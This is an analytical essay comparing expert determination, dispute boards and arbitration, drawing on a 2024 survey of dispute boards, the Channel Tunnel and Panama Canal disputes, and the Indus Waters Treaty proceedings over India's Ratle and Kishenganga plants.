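An expert's determination is not an arbitral award, so the winner cannot use the New York Convention to enforce it abroad. The winner has to sue on the contract, and the loser can raise its objections as a defence. The loser can also go to court first. In a judgment about a company called Wilky, published by The National Archives, an English judge held that the law requiring courts to pause a case in favour of arbitration did not apply to an expert determination clause, though the court could still choose to pause the case. The table compares the three procedures, using FIDIC's 2017 periods for the dispute board and English law for the expert.

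| | Expert determination | Binding dispute board | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A defined question, usually technical | Disputes under the contract | The whole dispute, both law and fact |
| Time | Whatever the parties agree | 84 days from referral | Often years |
| Finality | Normally final when given | Binding at once; final if nobody objects within 28 days | Final |
| Challenge | Fraud, bias, lack of authority or material departure from instructions; manifest error if the contract allows it | Full reconsideration in arbitration | Limited recourse to a court |
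| Enforcement | A court claim on the contract | Arbitration over the failure to comply, then the courts | National courts, with the New York Convention for foreign awards |

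## The record in major infrastructure projects

Until recently, the evidence on how well dispute boards work was mostly anecdotal, as Sir Vivian Ramsey acknowledges in his foreword to the survey by Nazzini and Macedo Moreira. Boards work in private, and a dispute that ends with the board produces no public judgment. The survey, which King's College London published in December 2024, is one of the broadest attempts to gather figures. Disputes from a few very large projects have reached the courts, and these cases show what can happen when a board's decision does not end the dispute.

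### What users report

Between March and July 2024, 213 respondents answered questions about projects from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 156 were individuals such as lawyers, engineers and board members, called practitioners below. Another 34 were companies and other commercial bodies, including owners and contractors. The rest were 18 institutions that appoint or help run boards and five organisations that finance projects. Together, the respondents reported 4,019 boards.

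Boards usually take about as long as their rules allow. The most common answer for the time from referral to decision was 76 to 90 days, chosen by 41 percent of practitioners and 33 percent of companies. FIDIC's limit is 84 days and the ICC's is 90. However, 6 percent of practitioners and 8 percent of companies said the process typically took more than 240 days. Both groups gave the complexity of the case as the main cause of delay, followed by the members' availability for practitioners and the members' skill for companies.

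The survey also asked how often parties followed a board's findings and how often one of them sent a notice of dissatisfaction. The table gives the answers as percentages of respondents. Between 117 and 122 practitioners answered each question, but only 23 to 25 companies did.

| | Always | Most of the time | Sometimes or rarely | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties followed recommendations (practitioners) | 26 | 40 | 20 | 13 |
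| Parties followed recommendations (companies) | 30 | 13 | 52 | 4 |
| Parties obeyed binding decisions (practitioners) | 32 | 38 | 23 | 8 |
| Parties obeyed binding decisions (companies) | 17 | 35 | 39 | 9 |
| A party sent a notice of dissatisfaction (practitioners) | 12 | 20 | 36 | 30 |
| A party sent a notice of dissatisfaction (companies) | 20 | 12 | 40 | 28 |

Judging by these answers, parties usually comply with a board's decisions. Seventy percent of practitioners said that parties complied with binding decisions always or most of the time, but only 52 percent of companies said the same, and about a quarter of companies said that parties rarely or never complied.

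Whether a board's decisions were binding seems to have made little difference to compliance. Among practitioners, 66 percent said that parties followed recommendations always or most of the time, four points fewer than for binding decisions. Among companies, the figures were 43 percent for recommendations and 52 percent for binding decisions, a difference of two firms out of 23. Nazzini and Macedo Moreira take this as a sign that boards are effective whether or not they can bind the parties. Another possible explanation is that parties who already expect to cooperate choose advisory boards, while those who expect trouble insist on binding decisions. The survey did not compare similar projects, so its results fit either explanation.

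Few board decisions seem to go on to arbitration or litigation. When asked how often this happened, 67 percent of practitioners and 72 percent of companies chose the lowest range, 0 to 10 percent of the time. Formal objections are much more common. Almost a third of practitioners said that a party objected always or most of the time, but only 9 percent said that more than 60 percent of decisions went on to later proceedings. Many notices of dissatisfaction must therefore be precautions that the party never follows up.

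When a dispute did go further, the later ruling was rarely or never substantially different from the board's, according to 79 percent of practitioners and 68 percent of companies. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for boards, because a losing party presumably pays for arbitration only when it thinks it has a good chance of winning.

About 85 percent of each group said boards had taken steps to prevent disputes, most often by holding regular meetings about progress and likely problems. Among practitioners, 45 percent said these steps commonly avoided the dispute completely. Companies most often said the dispute became somewhat smaller. Such answers involve a lot of guesswork, since nobody can know whether a disagreement that faded after a site meeting would have become a formal claim without it.

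Boards are cheap compared with the projects they serve. About half of the practitioners and about half of the companies put the total cost at no more than 0.5 percent of the project's value. Practitioners most often reported a total between $100,000 and $200,000, and companies between $200,000 and $300,000. The board's retainer, or regular fee, was most often less than $25,000 a year. The ICC's default formula would usually give much more, so parties evidently often agree on a lower fee. Still, of the seven companies that had considered a board and decided against it, six gave cost as a reason.

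### How far to trust the answers

These respondents were not a random sample. People who complete a long questionnaire about dispute boards probably care about them more than most. Sixty-five percent of the practitioners had sat on a board, and those who had were often judging work the parties had paid them to do.

Companies, which pay the fees and live with the decisions, rated boards less favorably than practitioners did. Only 46 percent of companies found boards very or extremely useful in avoiding disputes, compared with 86 percent of practitioners. Companies also reported suspecting bias more often. When asked how often they suspected it in a board's chair or sole member, 83 percent of practitioners chose the lowest range, 0 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent of companies. In both groups, the most common ground for suspicion was a member's relationship with one of the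 parties or its representatives. Yet the institutions that rule on formal challenges to members reported only four in six years and upheld none, so most of this suspicion never leads to a challenge before them.

Part of the difference may come from the kind of board each group had used. Of the companies' 217 boards, 59 percent were ad hoc, and Ramsey notes that parties often form such a board just as the project is ending. Of the practitioners' 1,692 boards, 1,165 were standing boards, which is 68.9 percent, although the survey's summary gives 69.9 percent.

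The total of 4,019 boards makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers added up the boards reported by the four groups, and they acknowledge that they could not remove duplicates because the answers were anonymous. A single board could be counted seven times if each of its three members, the owner, the contractor, the lender and an appointing institution all reported it. Four funders reported 1,891 of the boards, or 47 percent.

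The funders and institutions also did not answer the questions about compliance. Those answers come from practitioners and companies, who reported 1,909 boards between them. For about 44 percent of these boards, respondents did not say whether the board could bind the parties, and fewer than 600 definitely could. Respondents gave a general impression of compliance rather than a count of decisions obeyed, and each impression counted equally, whether the respondent had seen one board or thirty. The survey therefore does not show that parties obey 70 percent of binding decisions.

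The evidence is weakest on how often enforcement of a board's decision succeeds, the question that matters most to a party facing a determined opponent. Only 9 percent of the practitioners and 8 percent of the companies surveyed had been involved in enforcing a decision, and together they reported 34 proceedings. Ten practitioners gave a success rate, and three of them put it above 90 percent, though the survey's summary attributes that answer to "most" respondents. One of the two companies that answered put the rate at 10 percent or less.

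Earlier research was narrower. Nazzini and Macedo Moreira mention a 2001 survey by Kathleen Harmon, who asked 63 people at DRBF's annual meeting, not a neutral group, how effective boards were. DRBF's latest figures date from 2018 and cover only a few matters, such as how many decisions parties contested, took to arbitration and had overturned. The King's College survey covers far more, but it has the same basic weakness, because much of its evidence came from supporters of boards.

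### The Channel Tunnel

The tunnel between England and France is one of the closest parallels in construction to an agreement between states. The British and French governments granted a concession to build and operate it. In August 1986, the companies holding the concession (the owner) hired a joint venture of five British and five French construction firms. Their dispute reached Britain's highest court, the House of Lords, whose judgment in *Channel Group v Balfour Beatty Ltd* (1993) describes the dispute and the contract's terms.

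Clause 67 of the contract sent disputes first to a panel of three people acting as independent experts, not as arbitrators. The panel had 90 days to decide, and both sides then had to carry out the decision immediately, "unless and until" arbitrators revised it. If neither side gave notice of arbitration within another 90 days, the decision became final. Otherwise, three arbitrators sitting in Brussels under the ICC's rules would hear the case afresh, and the parties could bring new evidence. The clause thus contained the rule "comply now, arbitrate later" nine years before FIDIC adopted boards.

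Unlike decisions under FIDIC's later clauses, the panel's decisions were binding only if they were unanimous. If one of the three members dissented, the winner could be left with nothing to enforce, and the dispute would go on to arbitration. The unanimity rule may have reassured each side that the other's preferred expert could not outvote its own. Two governments might want the same reassurance, but the rule would let one expert block urgent relief.

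The contract also required the arbitrators to apply the principles common to English and French law, rather than one country's law alone. Where there were no common principles, they were to apply the general principles of international trade law that national and international tribunals had used. Each country's rules of public policy governed the work on its own side.

The dispute concerned the tunnel's cooling system. Originally, the contractors only had to design it, because nobody expected to need it when the tunnel opened. It then became clear that trains would need it from the first day, and in November 1987 the owner ordered the contractors to supply it as well. The parties could not agree on a price. In December 1989, the contractors said that they would soon have to order the pipes, and the owner agreed to reimburse their costs plus a margin until the price was settled.

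By the end of 1990, the contractors estimated the price at £112 million and the owner at £78 million. The real gap was larger than £34 million, because only the owner's figure included the cost of delay and disruption. In March 1991, the owner ended the interim payments and said it would pay what it considered proper. The contractors threatened to stop all work on the cooling system unless the owner met certain conditions, according to *Enforcing Arbitration Agreements and Interim Relief*, a law journal's note on the case. The owner asked the English courts for an injunction forbidding them to stop.

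Neither side was relying on the panel at this point. Under the contract, an owner's price that the contractors rejected was to go to the panel, and the contractors had to continue working with due diligence "in every case". The contractors were threatening to stop anyway, and the owner had gone to court.

In January 1993, the House of Lords unanimously halted the lawsuit because the owner had brought it in breach of an agreed method of resolving disputes, even though the first stage of that method was not an arbitration. The judges also held that an English court had the power to order the contractors to keep working while others decided the dispute, but should not use it in this case. Lord Browne-Wilkinson explained that a court can grant interim relief even if a foreign court or arbitrators will give the final decision.

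The judgment is valuable to anyone who wants a panel clause to hold, because the court refused to let a party bypass one. But the episode failed as a way of settling a price. The ruling came 22 months after the owner's letter, long enough for the panel to complete seven consecutive 90-day proceedings, and the judges decided only who should hear the dispute. Formal talks between the two sides were at a standstill when they ruled.

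### The Panama Canal expansion

The Panama Canal Authority, a public body, hired a consortium of European and Panamanian companies called Grupo Unidos por el Canal to design and build a third set of locks for larger ships. The project finished more than twenty months late, and the two sides disputed who should pay.

Much of the argument was about concrete. The contractor planned to crush basalt, a volcanic rock found on the site, for use as aggregate, the stone that makes up most of concrete's volume. According to Atkin Chambers, a set of construction barristers, the parties disagreed about the quality of the basalt, the design of the concrete mix, the ground conditions under the foundations and the contract's terms on testing laboratories. Adjudication boards exist for questions like these, many of which went to the project's board first.

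The board found for the contractor on some issues and against it on others. The Authority paid what the board said it owed. Both sides then went to arbitration, where the Authority sought to recover those payments and the contractor claimed money for the issues it had lost.

The tribunal sat in Miami under the ICC's rules. On 21 September 2020, more than four years after the new locks had opened, it ordered the contractor to pay the Authority $265 million. The figure comes from Chambers' *International Arbitration 2025* (2025), a legal publisher's guide. It is not an exact measure of the board's error, because the tribunal was deciding several issues at once and awards of this kind often include interest and legal costs. But the result seems clearly to have been a serious defeat for a contractor that had won important points before the board.

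The contractor then challenged the award, mainly on the ground that the arbitrators had not disclosed certain relationships. The ICC rejected a challenge to the arbitrators, and a US federal district court confirmed the award. In 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld that ruling and said that the contractor had fallen far short of the high threshold for setting an award aside. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. *Eleventh Circuit Enforces US$270 Million International Arbitration Award*, by the Authority's lawyers at Vinson & Elkins, calls this a complete victory. The amount in its title is rounded up.

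Supporters and critics of boards can both cite this case. The rule "pay now, argue later" worked as its designers intended. The Authority, a public owner, paid large sums it thought it did not owe, the contractor had the money during construction, and a tribunal with more time and evidence corrected the result. But the correction took years, and the Authority bore the risk that the contractor would be unable or unwilling to repay the money.

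The contractor also had reason to be unhappy, because a company that wins before a board may spend the money on wages and materials and then have to return it after the work is finished. A provisional payment is in effect a loan without agreed terms, so a careful contractor would hold some of it in reserve, which partly defeats the purpose of the payment.

### Public owners

The Panama Canal Authority paid, but many public owners are reluctant to. One company told Nazzini and Macedo Moreira that the staff of a government body are spending taxpayers' money and have no authority to accept a decision that is not final, so they will contest any decision against them, whatever its merits. The company concluded that a board's decision against a public owner has no value.

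The comment describes a real incentive. An official who pays $10 million because an arbitral award requires it can show the award to the auditors, but one who pays the same sum because three engineers decided it was due, when that decision can be challenged, may have to explain why the government didn't challenge it. Sending a notice of dissatisfaction takes little effort and protects the official, so it may well become automatic.

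But the company's conclusion goes too far, because a notice does not suspend the duty to pay. A ministry can object to every decision against it and still comply. The Authority in Panama complied while it prepared its claim for repayment. Problems arise when officials treat their right to object as a reason to withhold payment.

Public owners can also prevent a working board from forming. One respondent described an owner that refused to accept the member whom FIDIC's President had nominated, although the contract gave the President the power to appoint. Another had seen a party avoid appointing a member and go directly to arbitration. A third blamed slow proceedings on government bureaucracy. These single remarks cannot show how common such conduct is, but they match the tactics that FIDIC has spent two decades trying to block.

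If officials lack authority to pay on a provisional decision, the parties can address this before they sign. A government could pass a regulation, or include a term in the agreement, that requires a named ministry to comply with the panel's findings and sets aside a budget for doing so. Officials who complied would then be following an instruction instead of exercising judgment. In agreements between states, such a provision seems at least as important as the choice of experts, because every party is a public body.

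### Why boards succeed

Lenders are a major reason that projects have boards. The funders in the survey reported boards on 77 percent of their projects, compared with 51 percent for practitioners and 41 percent for companies. All four funders had policies favouring boards. One required a board on every construction project above 500 million rand. Another "strongly" encouraged its borrowers to use standing boards and recommended three members for projects above 10 billion yen. An owner that needs the loan has a reason to accept a board it would not otherwise have chosen, as on the El Cajon dam.

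It is less clear that lenders make parties obey. None of the four funders commonly took part in negotiating the agreement with the board, and they said they were only sometimes or rarely involved in its proceedings. Three had at some point considered a board for a project and then left it out. An owner may still comply because it fears for its next loan, but a survey about procedure would not show this. A company in the survey pointed out that the main lenders to private power and water projects do not require boards, so boards depend more on a particular group of public lenders than on lenders in general.

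Boards also deal mostly with time and money, which a tribunal can adjust later. In a survey, 84 percent of practitioners and 72 percent of companies listed extensions of time among the most frequent categories of claim. A contractor that gets another sixty days does not have to pay the owner damages for finishing sixty days late. If a tribunal later decides that thirty days would have been enough, the owner can claim damages for the other thirty. Even the very large sums paid in Panama could be returned.

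The Channel Tunnel dispute began over price and became harder to contain when it threatened the continuation of work. Damages would not easily have compensated the owner for a tunnel that could not open because it lacked cooling, so the owner sought an order to keep the contractors on site. Time lost when work or a service stops cannot be recovered, so disputes over stoppages have the greatest need for a quick decision, but mistaken decisions in these disputes are also the hardest to correct.

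The third common explanation is the continuing relationship between the owner and contractor, who have to finish the project together with the same standing board in place. On the second bore of the Eisenhower Tunnel, the parties accepted every board recommendation, though none was binding. Practitioners value this continuity, since 83 percent preferred standing boards to ad hoc ones. However, about a quarter of respondents said that boards met or visited less often than agreed.

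Mutual dependence does not guarantee good behaviour. The Channel Tunnel's owner and contractors needed each other to finish the project, and the contractors exploited this by threatening to stop work, and the owner by withholding money. Mutual dependence encourages compliance when both sides would lose about equally from a breakdown. If one side can better withstand a delay, as an AI provider often could, it can use the other's need as leverage.

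Decisions also tend to stand because many disputes are too small to be worth arbitrating. Practitioners most often put the value of claims at between $2 million and $5 million. Suppose a board orders an owner to pay $3 million, but the owner thinks $2 million is right and has an even chance of persuading a tribunal. Arbitration would save the owner an average of $500,000 before costs. If each side's costs were $600,000 and the loser had to pay both, the owner would pay an average of $600,000 in costs. It would do better to let the decision stand, even if it still believed the board was wrong.

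The same calculation favours continuing when the dispute is large. Even a one-in-ten chance of recovering $265 million is worth $26.5 million before costs, so the Authority in Panama had a strong reason to continue. One practitioner in the survey suspected that losing parties would reject even well-reasoned decisions above about $2 million and argue them again. The survey's figures suggest a higher threshold, since claims in that range are common and later proceedings are not. Still, its favourable results come mainly from disputes in which neither side had much to gain by continuing. In a dispute between governments over a strategic technology, at least one side usually would.

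## The Neutral Expert under the Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan, though hostile to each other, agreed in advance in the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 to let an engineer settle technical questions. The World Bank brokered the treaty, which gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones, the Indus, the Jhelum and the Chenab. The western rivers flow through Indian-controlled territory before reaching Pakistan. India may build hydroelectric plants there if their design stays within the treaty's limits, and the two governments have argued about those limits for decades.

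The disputed plants are run-of-river plants, which use the river's natural flow and store little water. India may hold back a limited amount, called pondage, to run the turbines when demand for electricity is highest. Pakistan fears that too much pondage, or gates set too low in a dam, would let India withhold water from Pakistani farmers or release it suddenly. India says it needs low gates to flush out silt, which would otherwise fill the reservoir.

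### The Commission, the expert and the Court

Each government appoints a commissioner, and the two form the Permanent Indus Commission, which must first examine any question about the treaty. If the commissioners cannot agree, Article IX provides two routes (American Society of International Law [ASIL], 2025). Either commissioner can ask for a Neutral Expert to decide a "difference" on one of the 23 technical questions in Annexure F, such as whether a plant's design meets the treaty's criteria. Anything else is a "dispute", which the governments must try to settle by negotiation. If they fail, it can go to a seven-member Court of Arbitration under Annexure G.

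The Neutral Expert must be a highly qualified engineer. According to the World Bank, he must give each side an adequate hearing and decide as soon as possible, and his decision is binding. Under Annexure F, it also binds any later Court on matters within his competence. If the commissioners disagree about whether a question is on the list, he decides that too. In English law, by contrast, a court always makes the final decision on an expert's jurisdiction.

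Under Annexure G, either government can ask the Court of Arbitration for interim measures to protect its interests or to avoid prejudicing the final outcome. Annexure F, which governs the Neutral Expert, contains no such provision. So although he can rule with final effect that a dam breaks the treaty, he has no express power to stop construction in the meantime.

### Baglihar

Pakistan was the first to use the expert procedure, in a dispute over the Baglihar plant that India was building on the Chenab. The World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, who gave his determination on 12 February 2007. The Bank says the case took about a year and a half.

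Lafitte changed three features of the design. He cut the freeboard, the height of the dam above the highest planned water level, from 4.5 metres to 3. He reduced the pondage by about 13 percent, from 37.5 million cubic metres to 32.56 million. He also required India to raise the intake, where water enters for the turbines, by 3 metres. But he let India keep the low gated spillway, which lets floodwater through the dam, although Pakistan had objected strongly to it.

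India accepted the changes, and the plant began operating the following year. India did not lose much by complying, since it gave up some height and storage but kept the dam and its gates. Baglihar is therefore good evidence that a government will make modest alterations when an expert tells it to, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if told to rebuild a spillway.

Lafitte had also interpreted the treaty's limits in the light of modern engineering practice, and concluded that India could lower a reservoir below its "dead storage" level to flush out silt. Dead storage is the water at the bottom that a plant may not use to generate power. This interpretation mattered to Pakistan beyond Baglihar because India was planning more dams.

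### The Kishenganga court

Pakistan contested the point in its next case, about the Kishenganga plant on a tributary of the Jhelum. India's Ministry of Water Resources records that a seven-member Court was set up in 2010 at Pakistan's request. India planned to divert the river's water through a tunnel into another tributary, and whether the treaty allowed this was plainly a legal question.

The Court of Arbitration issued its *Order on the Interim Measures Application of Pakistan Dated June 6, 2011* on 23 September 2011, 109 days after the application. The Court let India continue with most of the project but barred permanent works on the river that might hinder the flow's return to its natural channel, as Dawn reported at the time. India could keep digging its tunnel, because a dry tunnel did Pakistan no harm, but it could not complete the dam.

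The Court also set a fairly low threshold for such orders. According to the summary in *Award in the Arbitration regarding the Indus Waters Kishenganga* (2013), a government does not have to prove urgency or irreparable injury, which the International Court of Justice would require. A measure is "necessary" if the Court needs it to preserve its ability to give a proper award. The summary also refers to the principle that a state builds at its own risk while a case is pending.

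In February 2013 the Court allowed India to divert the water, and in December it required India to leave at least 9 cubic metres per second in the river. It also held that India may not lower a reservoir below dead storage to flush out silt, except in an unforeseen emergency. Lafitte had decided the opposite in the Baglihar case. The Court did not overturn his ruling, but held that an expert's determination applies only to the plant he examined.

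India therefore kept its gates at Baglihar but lost the wider argument. The result resembles private law, where an expert's measurement is harder to challenge than the expert's reading of a contract. In August 2025 a new Court went further, holding that the Court's awards have controlling effect on later Neutral Experts, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025). Lafitte had relied on best practices in 2007, but the new Court held in the same award that Indian designs must follow the treaty's own terms, not India's view of "best practices", as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights* (2025) reported.

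### Two cases about the same dams

The Court of Arbitration that issued the August 2025 award was set up after a dispute over two plants. Pakistan objected to further features of the 330-megawatt Kishenganga plant and to the design of Ratle, an 850-megawatt plant on the Chenab. It asked for a Neutral Expert in 2015 but requested arbitration instead on 19 August 2016, according to a procedural order of the Court. The Court's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* gives 4 October 2016 as the date when India asked for a Neutral Expert.

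Both requests depended on the World Bank, which appoints the expert and helps to fill the Court. The Bank feared that the two bodies might reach conflicting results, and in December 2016 it paused both processes. The pause lasted almost six years. *Indus Waters Treaty, 1960* (2022), from a Pakistani policy institute, claims that the pause caused Pakistan irreparable damage. The institute is partisan, but India did open the Kishenganga plant in 2018, about four years before the Bank made the appointments.

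The Bank had no authority to decide who was right, but its inaction helped the side that was building. Like FIDIC's contracts, the treaty named an appointing body, but it provided no substitute if that body delayed.

On 13 October 2022 the World Bank appointed Michel Lino, a French dam engineer, as Neutral Expert. By then it had also chosen Sean Murphy, an American law professor, to chair the Court, according to The Express Tribune. India took part in Lino's proceedings but boycotted the Court, and sent its objections to the Bank by letter. The Court has sat with five members because India never named the two it could have chosen. In July 2023 the Court unanimously rejected India's objections.

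Pakistan disputed Lino's competence. He visited both plants in June 2024, heard both governments in September, and decided on 7 January 2025 that he could rule on all the points India had put to him. Each government now had a case about the same dams under way in the forum it preferred.

### The request for a pause

India was building Ratle all this time. Pakistan wrote to Lino in December 2024 and twice in February 2025 to ask for directions that would keep his eventual decision effective. It was mainly worried about the orifice spillway, a set of gated openings through the dam, well below the reservoir's surface.

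The fullest account is the Permanent Court of Arbitration's press release, *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026). The organisation provides the registry for both cases but does not make the Court's rulings, which newspapers often attribute to it. Pakistan wanted India to provide a detailed construction schedule and formally promise 45 days' notice of any change to it. Pakistan also wanted a formal promise that India would not pour concrete up to the crest of the orifice spillway, at an elevation of 985 metres, until at least 30 days after Lino's second site visit.

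Pakistan wanted to pause only one part of the dam's construction, long enough for Lino to consider the consequences. It based the request on his powers under paragraphs 6 and 8 of Annexure F and on what it called an inherent competence to safeguard the process. India answered that such directions would have the same effect as interim measures, which a Neutral Expert could not order.

Lino refused the pause on 11 April 2025. He reasoned that Paragraph 6 let him determine the procedure of the case, but a pause in concreting would go further and affect the construction of the plant. Paragraph 8 could not support the request either, because it dealt with the facilities that the governments must provide for the proceedings. He did order India to submit an updated schedule by 25 April, with the dates on which it would procure the gates for the spillway and intakes.

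This reading of his powers is narrow but easy to defend. The drafters gave interim powers to the Court in one annexure and left them out of the other, probably on purpose. If Lino had claimed such a power, he would also have given India a reason to reject his final decision, on the ground that he had exceeded his authority.

The Neutral Expert then compared India's schedule with his own. India planned to start the concrete for the spillway and intakes at the end of 2025 and finish in the second half of 2027. His decision could reasonably be expected in 2027, so India might complete the work before he ruled on it. He warned that his decision could affect the design, and that India might have to modify excavations, concrete structures and machinery already in place. India had assured him that it understood that a final decision would be binding, so he took the matter no further.

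Lino warned India of the risk before it poured the concrete, so India cannot easily argue later that it would be unfair to make it rebuild the spillway. But the warning does not prevent construction. If Lino eventually finds that the openings are too low, India will have to tear out part of a finished dam, and a government is much less likely to do that than to change a drawing.

### India withdraws from its own case

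The assurance Lino had relied on was soon in doubt. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of involvement, which Pakistan denied. On 23 April, India announced that it was placing the treaty "in abeyance", along with other measures that DW describes. This was 12 days after Lino's letter and two days before the updated schedule was due. India had still not submitted the schedule in January 2026.

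In May and June, India told Lino that the site visits and hearings could not go ahead and asked him to put the case on hold. Pakistan replied that the state that starts a case cannot withdraw it without the other side's agreement. Lino refused India's request on 17 June, reasoning that a suspension would last until India changed its position and would let one party decide when the case stopped and resumed. He did not rule on whether holding the treaty in abeyance was lawful, because both governments had told him that question was outside his competence.

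India then stopped taking part, although it had brought the case and had argued since 2016 that a Neutral Expert should hear it. Lino went ahead with the next meeting without India, in Vienna from 17 to 21 November 2025. Pakistan presented its case for three days and, after a day's break, answered his questions, which also covered India's written arguments. He sent India the transcript and invited comments, but received none. He has told India that it can return at any time.

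The quality of a decision made without one party depends on when that party leaves. When India withdrew, Lino already had its main written case from August 2023, the data he had ordered it to produce, and his own observations from nine days at the two plants. He might never have been able to visit the plants if India had stayed away from the beginning.

### The refusal to split the case

At the Vienna meeting, Pakistan asked Lino to decide the most urgent questions first, ruling on Ratle's spillways, outlets, intakes and freeboard by mid-June 2026 and on pondage and everything else by the end of January 2027. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* (2025), a letter written on Lino's behalf, quotes the reasons Pakistan's commissioner gave. On India's schedule, concreting up to the crest of the orifice spillway would begin on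 14 December 2025 and end on 31 January 2027. The commissioner said that undoing it after that would be difficult, expensive and perhaps impossible.

Lino refused on 18 December. He said that the parts of the design were closely related and that pondage was the natural place to start. He could have assumed a dead storage level for an early ruling, but he might then have found, on turning to pondage, that he had overlooked something, which he thought could "fatally compromise" the quality of his decision. Pakistan had also asked him to identify alternative designs that would comply with the treaty, which required him to consider each plant as a whole. He thought that saving a few months did not justify the risk. He also gave little weight to press reports that construction had sped up, because the same reports described the project as behind schedule.

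The refusal seems sensible from an engineering standpoint, but Lino had to be this careful partly because his ruling would be final. A dispute board could have given its best answer on the spillway within weeks, subject to later correction. Lino could not rule provisionally, so Pakistan had to wait for a complete ruling.

In December 2025 the Neutral Expert planned to give his final decision on 29 January 2027, two days before the concrete was due to reach the crest of the orifice spillway. The decision is now expected in July 2027. Meanwhile, the Court decided some of the law on pondage in an award of 15 May 2026. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) explains that India must base its calculation on realistic and defensible projections of a plant's capacity and of the demand it will serve, and may not inflate either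 projection to justify storing more water.

In effect, the Court now interprets the treaty and Lino applies it to two plants. This division of labour is workable, but it puts him in a difficult position. If he follows the Court's method, India can say that his decision rests on the awards of a body it considers unlawful. If he does not, Pakistan can say that he has ignored awards that bind him.

The Neutral Expert had not given a final award by late August 2026, although several websites, including the exam-preparation site Anantam IAS, have described one from that year. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's official case page, *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*, still listed the case as pending and gave no date for a final award. The latest letter to the two governments on the page was dated 13 August. The page also lists terms of reference for specialists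 in modelling, so Lino was still gathering technical evidence months after the supposed award.

### The Court's interim order

Pakistan eventually asked the Court of Arbitration for interim measures at Ratle, which Lino could not grant. It applied on 4 March 2026, according to Arab News. Some of the evidence Pakistan wanted to use was in the expert's files and not before the Court. The Court's *Procedural Order No. 22* (2026) records that Pakistan had to ask for directions about documents from his proceedings the day after it applied.

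The Court held a hearing in April, which India did not attend, and ruled unanimously on 31 August. India may not pour concrete for the dam wall or the power intake above specified levels until 90 days after Lino's final decision. It must also notify the Court, Lino and Pakistan of any change to the construction schedule. Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports that the Court rejected two further requests, one to affirm that India was building at its own risk and one to order India to return to full compliance while the treaty's status was still open. Such an order would have had little use, because the Court settled the treaty's status on the same day.

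The order lets India keep building below the specified levels and elsewhere on the site. It is therefore narrower than the order to halt construction of the plant described in a news report that Ziegler (2026) reposted in *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement*. As in 2011, the Court left most of the work alone and restricted the part that could make a later ruling pointless, but this time someone other than the Court will make that ruling.

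The table shows the main legal steps alongside the schedule that India provided in February 2025, as Pakistan's commissioner described it. The work may have fallen behind that schedule.

| Date | Work due at Ratle | Legal step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2025 | | Lino refuses to seek a pause |
| 7 November 2025 | Excavation of the riverbed ends | |
| 14 December 2025 | Concreting to the crest of the orifice spillway begins | |
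| 18 December 2025 | | Lino refuses to split the case |
| 31 August 2026 | | The Court limits concreting |
| 31 January 2027 | Concreting of the orifice spillway reaches its crest | |
| 15 February 2027 | Concreting of the surface spillway reaches its crest | |
| July 2027 | | Lino expects to give his final decision |
| About October 2027 | | The Court's limits end |

The Court took 180 days to rule on the application, more than twice as long as a FIDIC board has for a full decision. By then, according to India's schedule, workers had been concreting the orifice spillway for more than eight months. Pakistan caused some of the delay by applying to the Court almost eleven months after Lino had refused the pause. Even so, the order came five months before the concrete was due to reach the crest, early enough to affect construction if India obeyed it.

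### India's case and Pakistan's case

India objected to the Court long before it put the treaty in abeyance. It reads Article IX as a sequence in which the Commission comes first, the expert deals with technical questions, and a Court hears only what remains. *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), an opinion article in the Jamaica Gleaner, makes a similar argument and stresses that a Court can be set up only by agreement or after negotiation or mediation has failed. The treaty also bars taking a difference to a Court while a Neutral Expert is dealing with it. India concludes that the Court is illegally constituted and that its rulings have no effect. Its foreign ministry calls the Court's creation a "grave violation" of the treaty.

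India describes the abeyance as a sovereign decision over which the Court has no jurisdiction. It says the treaty will stay in abeyance until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably gives up its support for cross-border terrorism. India has also argued that circumstances have changed since 1960, including its population size and its need for clean energy.

Pakistan points out that it requested arbitration in August 2016, when no neutral expert was considering any question. It says the same questions arise at one Indian dam after another, so it needs an interpretation that applies to all of them. According to Pakistan Times' *Pakistan rejects India’s objections to Indus Waters Treaty arbitration ruling*, Pakistan's Foreign Office maintains that the Court was formed under the treaty and has already confirmed its own jurisdiction. Pakistan also insists that neither government can suspend the treaty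 alone.

The Court agreed with Pakistan on suspension, finding that only an agreement between the two governments could change or end the treaty. India had presented no reasons in court, so the Court considered those India had given in public. It rejected arguments based on sovereignty, alleged terrorism, disputes over projects, changed circumstances and armed conflict.

India's complaint about parallel cases has some merit, because the World Bank saw the same danger and two bodies could have given conflicting rulings on one spillway. But the complaint does not explain why India left Lino's proceedings, which it had always considered legitimate. India's position on abeyance is harder to accept. If a government could suspend a treaty and with it the procedure for settling disputes, nobody could rule on whether the suspension was lawful. The Court had held in June 2025 that neither party alone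 could suspend a case already under way.

India rejected the August order at once. Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) reported in October that its terms had not changed. On 20 November a foreign ministry spokesman repeated that the position was the same, according to the Tamil newspaper Dinamalar (2026). It remains unclear whether India has kept the concrete below the Court's levels.

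### The cost of having no interim power

Experts can manage without interim powers if they decide quickly. The longer a case lasts, the more the party that controls the site can settle the question by building. Baglihar took about a year and a half, and India could still make the changes the expert required. Lino's case will have taken about four years and nine months if he decides in July 2027, on top of a pause of almost six years before his appointment.

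Pakistan obtained an interim order only because a second case happened to be under way. If India is right that the two cases could not lawfully proceed together, nobody could have limited the concreting while Lino was at work, because the treaty gives the power to order interim measures to one body and the urgent technical questions to another. A treaty can avoid this gap by giving the expert a limited interim power, or by letting a party apply to a court for interim relief without moving the technical question there.

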